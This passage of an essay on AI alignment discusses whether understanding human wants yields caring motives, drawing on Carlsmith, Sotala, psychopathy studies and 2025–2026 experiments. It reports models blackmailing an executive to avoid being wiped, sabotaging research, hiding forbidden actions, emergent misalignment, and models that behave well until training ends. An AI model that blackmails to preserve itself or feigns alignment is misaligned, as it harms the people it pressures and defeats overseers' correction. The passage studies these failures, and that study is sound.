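The philosopher Joe Carlsmith builds on this difference in a November 2025 essay, written shortly before he joined Anthropic. Natural selection couldn't make people want to spread their genes as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model learns what helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty are from human text early in its development. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand honesty without being motivated by it, and claims only that having the concept so early makes the concept more likely to shape the system's motives.

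If a model has already learned from human text what people want, training could plausibly lead it to act on that concept. Training changes a network in small steps, and a motive that uses an existing concept should take fewer steps than one that needs a new concept. However, the model also learns from human text what flattery is and what a rater will probably approve of. These concepts are available just as early, so training on people's ratings could produce a motive based on them instead.

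Carlsmith also objects that pessimists count every strange incident as evidence that alignment is hard but don't count good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. He has a point, although good behaviour is stronger evidence when the system would have gained something by misbehaving. A fraudster gives strangers correct directions because he would gain nothing by lying to them.

His other argument is that the motives don't have to be exactly right. He accepts that a system pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as possible would ruin the future, but he thinks developers should build systems that follow instructions safely instead. Whether such a system goes rogue depends, in his framework, on four things:

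1. How satisfied it is with the best option that isn't rogue.
2. How averse it is to the rogue action itself.
3. How much it wants to avoid the consequences of a failed attempt.
4. How much it wants the power that success would bring.

A man might not cheat a widow out of her money because he cares about her, or because he refuses to lie to anyone. Refusing to lie requires much less knowledge of what she wants. If Carlsmith is right, a machine could therefore be fairly safe without being especially good at inferring what people want, though it would be a worse assistant. He acknowledges that such a system may look for the closest alternative that its constraints allow, as a man who won't lie but badly wants the widow's money can mislead her with true statements. Carlsmith still calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to turn down power.

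### Whether simulating a want brings a wish to satisfy it

The preference fulfilment hypothesis, which Kaj Sotala proposed on LessWrong, suggests a closer connection between knowing and wanting:

1. To predict what a friend will do, a person simulates her, including what she would like.
2. The simulation runs partly on the machinery that produces the person's own likes and dislikes.
3. Imagining that the friend gets what she wants is therefore somewhat rewarding, which gives the person a reason to bring it about.

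If this is right, a machine that understood people by simulating them might need only a small addition to start caring about them. Sotala argued that the addition can't be very complicated, because human infants and dogs seem to have something like it.

A critic answered that evolution had a very long time to build that drive, so its presence in dogs doesn't make it simple. Infants and dogs are also weak optimisers, and a flawed version of the drive does little harm in them. The critic also shared the worry Yudkowsky put to Hibbard, that a machine rewarded for approval might mass-produce things that express approval. Sotala conceded that this was reasonable but pointed out that people do come to care about one another's happiness, so something must usually steer them away from such substitutes.

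Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by manipulation, shallow emotion and a lack of remorse. If understanding what other people want automatically produced concern for them, people with psychopathy should be bad at understanding others. In 2003, Richell and colleagues asked psychopathic offenders to judge what people were thinking or feeling from photographs of their eyes, and found them no worse at it than other offenders.

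In 2010 Alice Jones and colleagues compared boys with psychopathic tendencies and boys with autism. Those with psychopathic tendencies could work out what others were thinking but reported less concern for the victims of aggression. The boys with autism had trouble with this but were about as concerned for victims as other boys. Understanding what others think and caring about harm to them can therefore each be weak while the other is intact, which is hard to explain if they are one mechanism.

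But people with psychopathy may be less likely to take another person's perspective automatically. Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018) showed 106 male prisoners a figure in a room with dots on the walls. People usually take longer to count the dots they can see when the figure can see a different number, apparently because they register its view without trying. Prisoners who scored high on psychopathy were less affected, although they could take the figure's view when asked to. Some psychologists doubt that this task measures perspective-taking, because an arrow in place of the figure slows people down in much the same way.

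A brain-scanning study in 2013 found a similar difference. Harma Meffert and colleagues showed 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men films of hands caressing, hurting or rejecting each other. The offenders had less activity than the other men in brain areas that respond when a person is touched or hurt themselves. When the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films felt, the difference became much smaller.

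This evidence rules out the strong version of the hypothesis, in which anyone who can simulate a want is moved by it. It fits a weaker version, in which caring about people depends on simulating them habitually, without being asked. Meffert and colleagues didn't test whether the offenders treated anyone better after trying to empathise, so the study can't show that more simulation would have made them kinder.

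Even the weaker version may not apply to language models. A language model has no pain of its own to draw on when it simulates someone else's, and it can continue a story from the fraudster's point of view as fluently as from the widow's. Developers would have to add something that makes the model give weight to the widow's point of view.

### Teaching reasons for good behaviour

Experiments on trained models can show whether developers know how to make a system act on what it knows people want. Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed people in a fictional test. In the test, an AI agent with access to company email learns that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes reasoning typical of the models that blackmailed him, in which the model acknowledged that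 using the affair "could be considered blackmail" but went ahead because the stakes were high. Such a model understands what Kyle wants, since the threat would be useless otherwise.

Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved across three tests that gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

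| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, so nothing in it resembles an agent with Kyle's emails. Yet it worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that closely resembled the tests. The reasons mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each answer in the advice data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and without that step the rate was 19%.

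The model trained on advice also did better on a separate audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour on such audits, so it mainly made the tests less useful. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter post about the work, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios, so their scores are weaker evidence of good behaviour than the perfect score of Opus 4.5, which hadn't.

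In another experiment, the researchers started with a model that had not yet learned to be an assistant. They trained it on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, none of them written to resemble the tests. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models which recalled more of the constitution tended to blackmail less, although a model could in principle memorise the constitution without adopting it. Teaching facts about how an AI should behave evidently changed behaviour, though the training also included stories that showed characters acting on those facts.

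Models that could recall the constitution did not always act on it. Later reinforcement learning improved their recall but not their answers to open-ended questions about their values. Models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. In one test, Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name, so to some extent the model had learned how a character called Claude behaves.

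*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the same company seven months later, is less encouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. AI agents have since attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions that their instructions ruled out.

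The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious training data generalised badly. They arrived at the better data by trying many versions, and they don't fully understand why it worked. Lindsey also reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers are less likely to notice a bad motive in the text.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) offer some grounds for optimism. They had AI agents search for ways to train out ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, developers could already measure all ten faults, and this kind of search can't target a fault nobody has thought to measure.

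### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Training can also make a model's motives worse unintentionally. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AIs should enslave people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The effect mostly disappeared when the user in the examples asked for the same kind of code for a security course. The model seems to have generalised from the motive the examples implied rather than from the code, much as Claude learned more from reasons than from refusals.

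*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to something the model had before the harmful training. A network represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, and a direction is a pattern of changes to that list. The researchers found a few directions common to four unrelated kinds of harmful training. Removing these directions during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had received no harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These rates depend heavily on which questions researchers ask, but comparing the conditions is still informative.

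*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports similar results in four open models. Strengthening single internal features linked to traits such as deception or manipulation made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of answers. Adjusting such features in misaligned models returned their behaviour almost to normal. The researchers also searched for web pages that activated the features and found stories about villains and domination. Training on those pages didn't reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers made from the same content did.

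None of these adjustments teaches a model anything about people, so if one of them restores normal behaviour, the harmful training can't have erased the knowledge that normal behaviour requires. This is indirect evidence that the training changes the model's motive but not this knowledge. A direct test would measure how well a model predicts what people want before and after the harmful training.

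It also suggests that specifying the motive may take little information once the model has the knowledge. If the list has 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each, one direction takes 8 kilobytes, far less than the network takes. But a direction that changes how villainous a model is on test questions doesn't specify what the model should do in every situation. A developer also has to find the right direction among a vast number of possible ones.

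Developers can't always prevent such changes by removing bad examples. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that committed blackmail in the fictional test. They traced much of the blackmail to the model that had written Gemini's training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the blackmail, but deleting the prompts didn't. The tendency apparently remained in the rest of the data in a form nobody could identify.

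### When understanding comes before goals

The order-of-construction argument doesn't describe language models, which understand a good deal about people before developers train goals into them. That training can use concepts the model already has. The advice data succeeded for this reason, since three million tokens could hardly teach a network what blackmail is and why it is wrong, but they could get a model that already knew both to act on that knowledge.

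The new order has its own difficulty, because a model that has read human text understands bad characters as well as good ones. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could use a model's internal activity before narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. What a model learns first therefore affects what later training does to it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites an argument by Soligo and colleagues that harmful training has broad effects because a general change of character is easier for the training process to find than a narrow one. That supports Carlsmith's idea that training uses whatever is already available, but what is available includes bad characters.

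The old argument is also still right that a machine whose goals have gone wrong has no reason to replace them with its makers' goals, however well it understands what they meant. Understanding could even make the error harder to correct, since a model that knows what its trainers want to see could behave well until training ends. Carlsmith says that aiming for safe instruction-following instead of exactly right goals doesn't remove this danger.

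Developers can still correct the error if they find it while they can retrain the model, as Anthropic did with blackmail. Sotala and his critic discussed doing this repeatedly, each time making a system slightly more capable and then using its better understanding to improve its goals. The critic doubted that anyone could keep the system's goals in step with its capabilities up to very high levels. *Returning to ARC* describes developers' tools for controlling how models generalise as "very crude", and guesses that existing methods have a 20 to 30% chance of failing before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

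The experiments so far don't test the hardest case, which is long training on tasks that reward success by any means. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents survived reinforcement learning, but they used tasks meant to make the model harmless. Long training that rewards success by any means could have a different effect, and they don't claim that their methods would prevent it. A system that gained most of its abilities from simulation or self-play, as Leela did, would lack the early human concepts that Carlsmith's argument depends on. If its developers had to give it goals before it had learned much about people, the original order-of-construction argument would apply to it almost unchanged.
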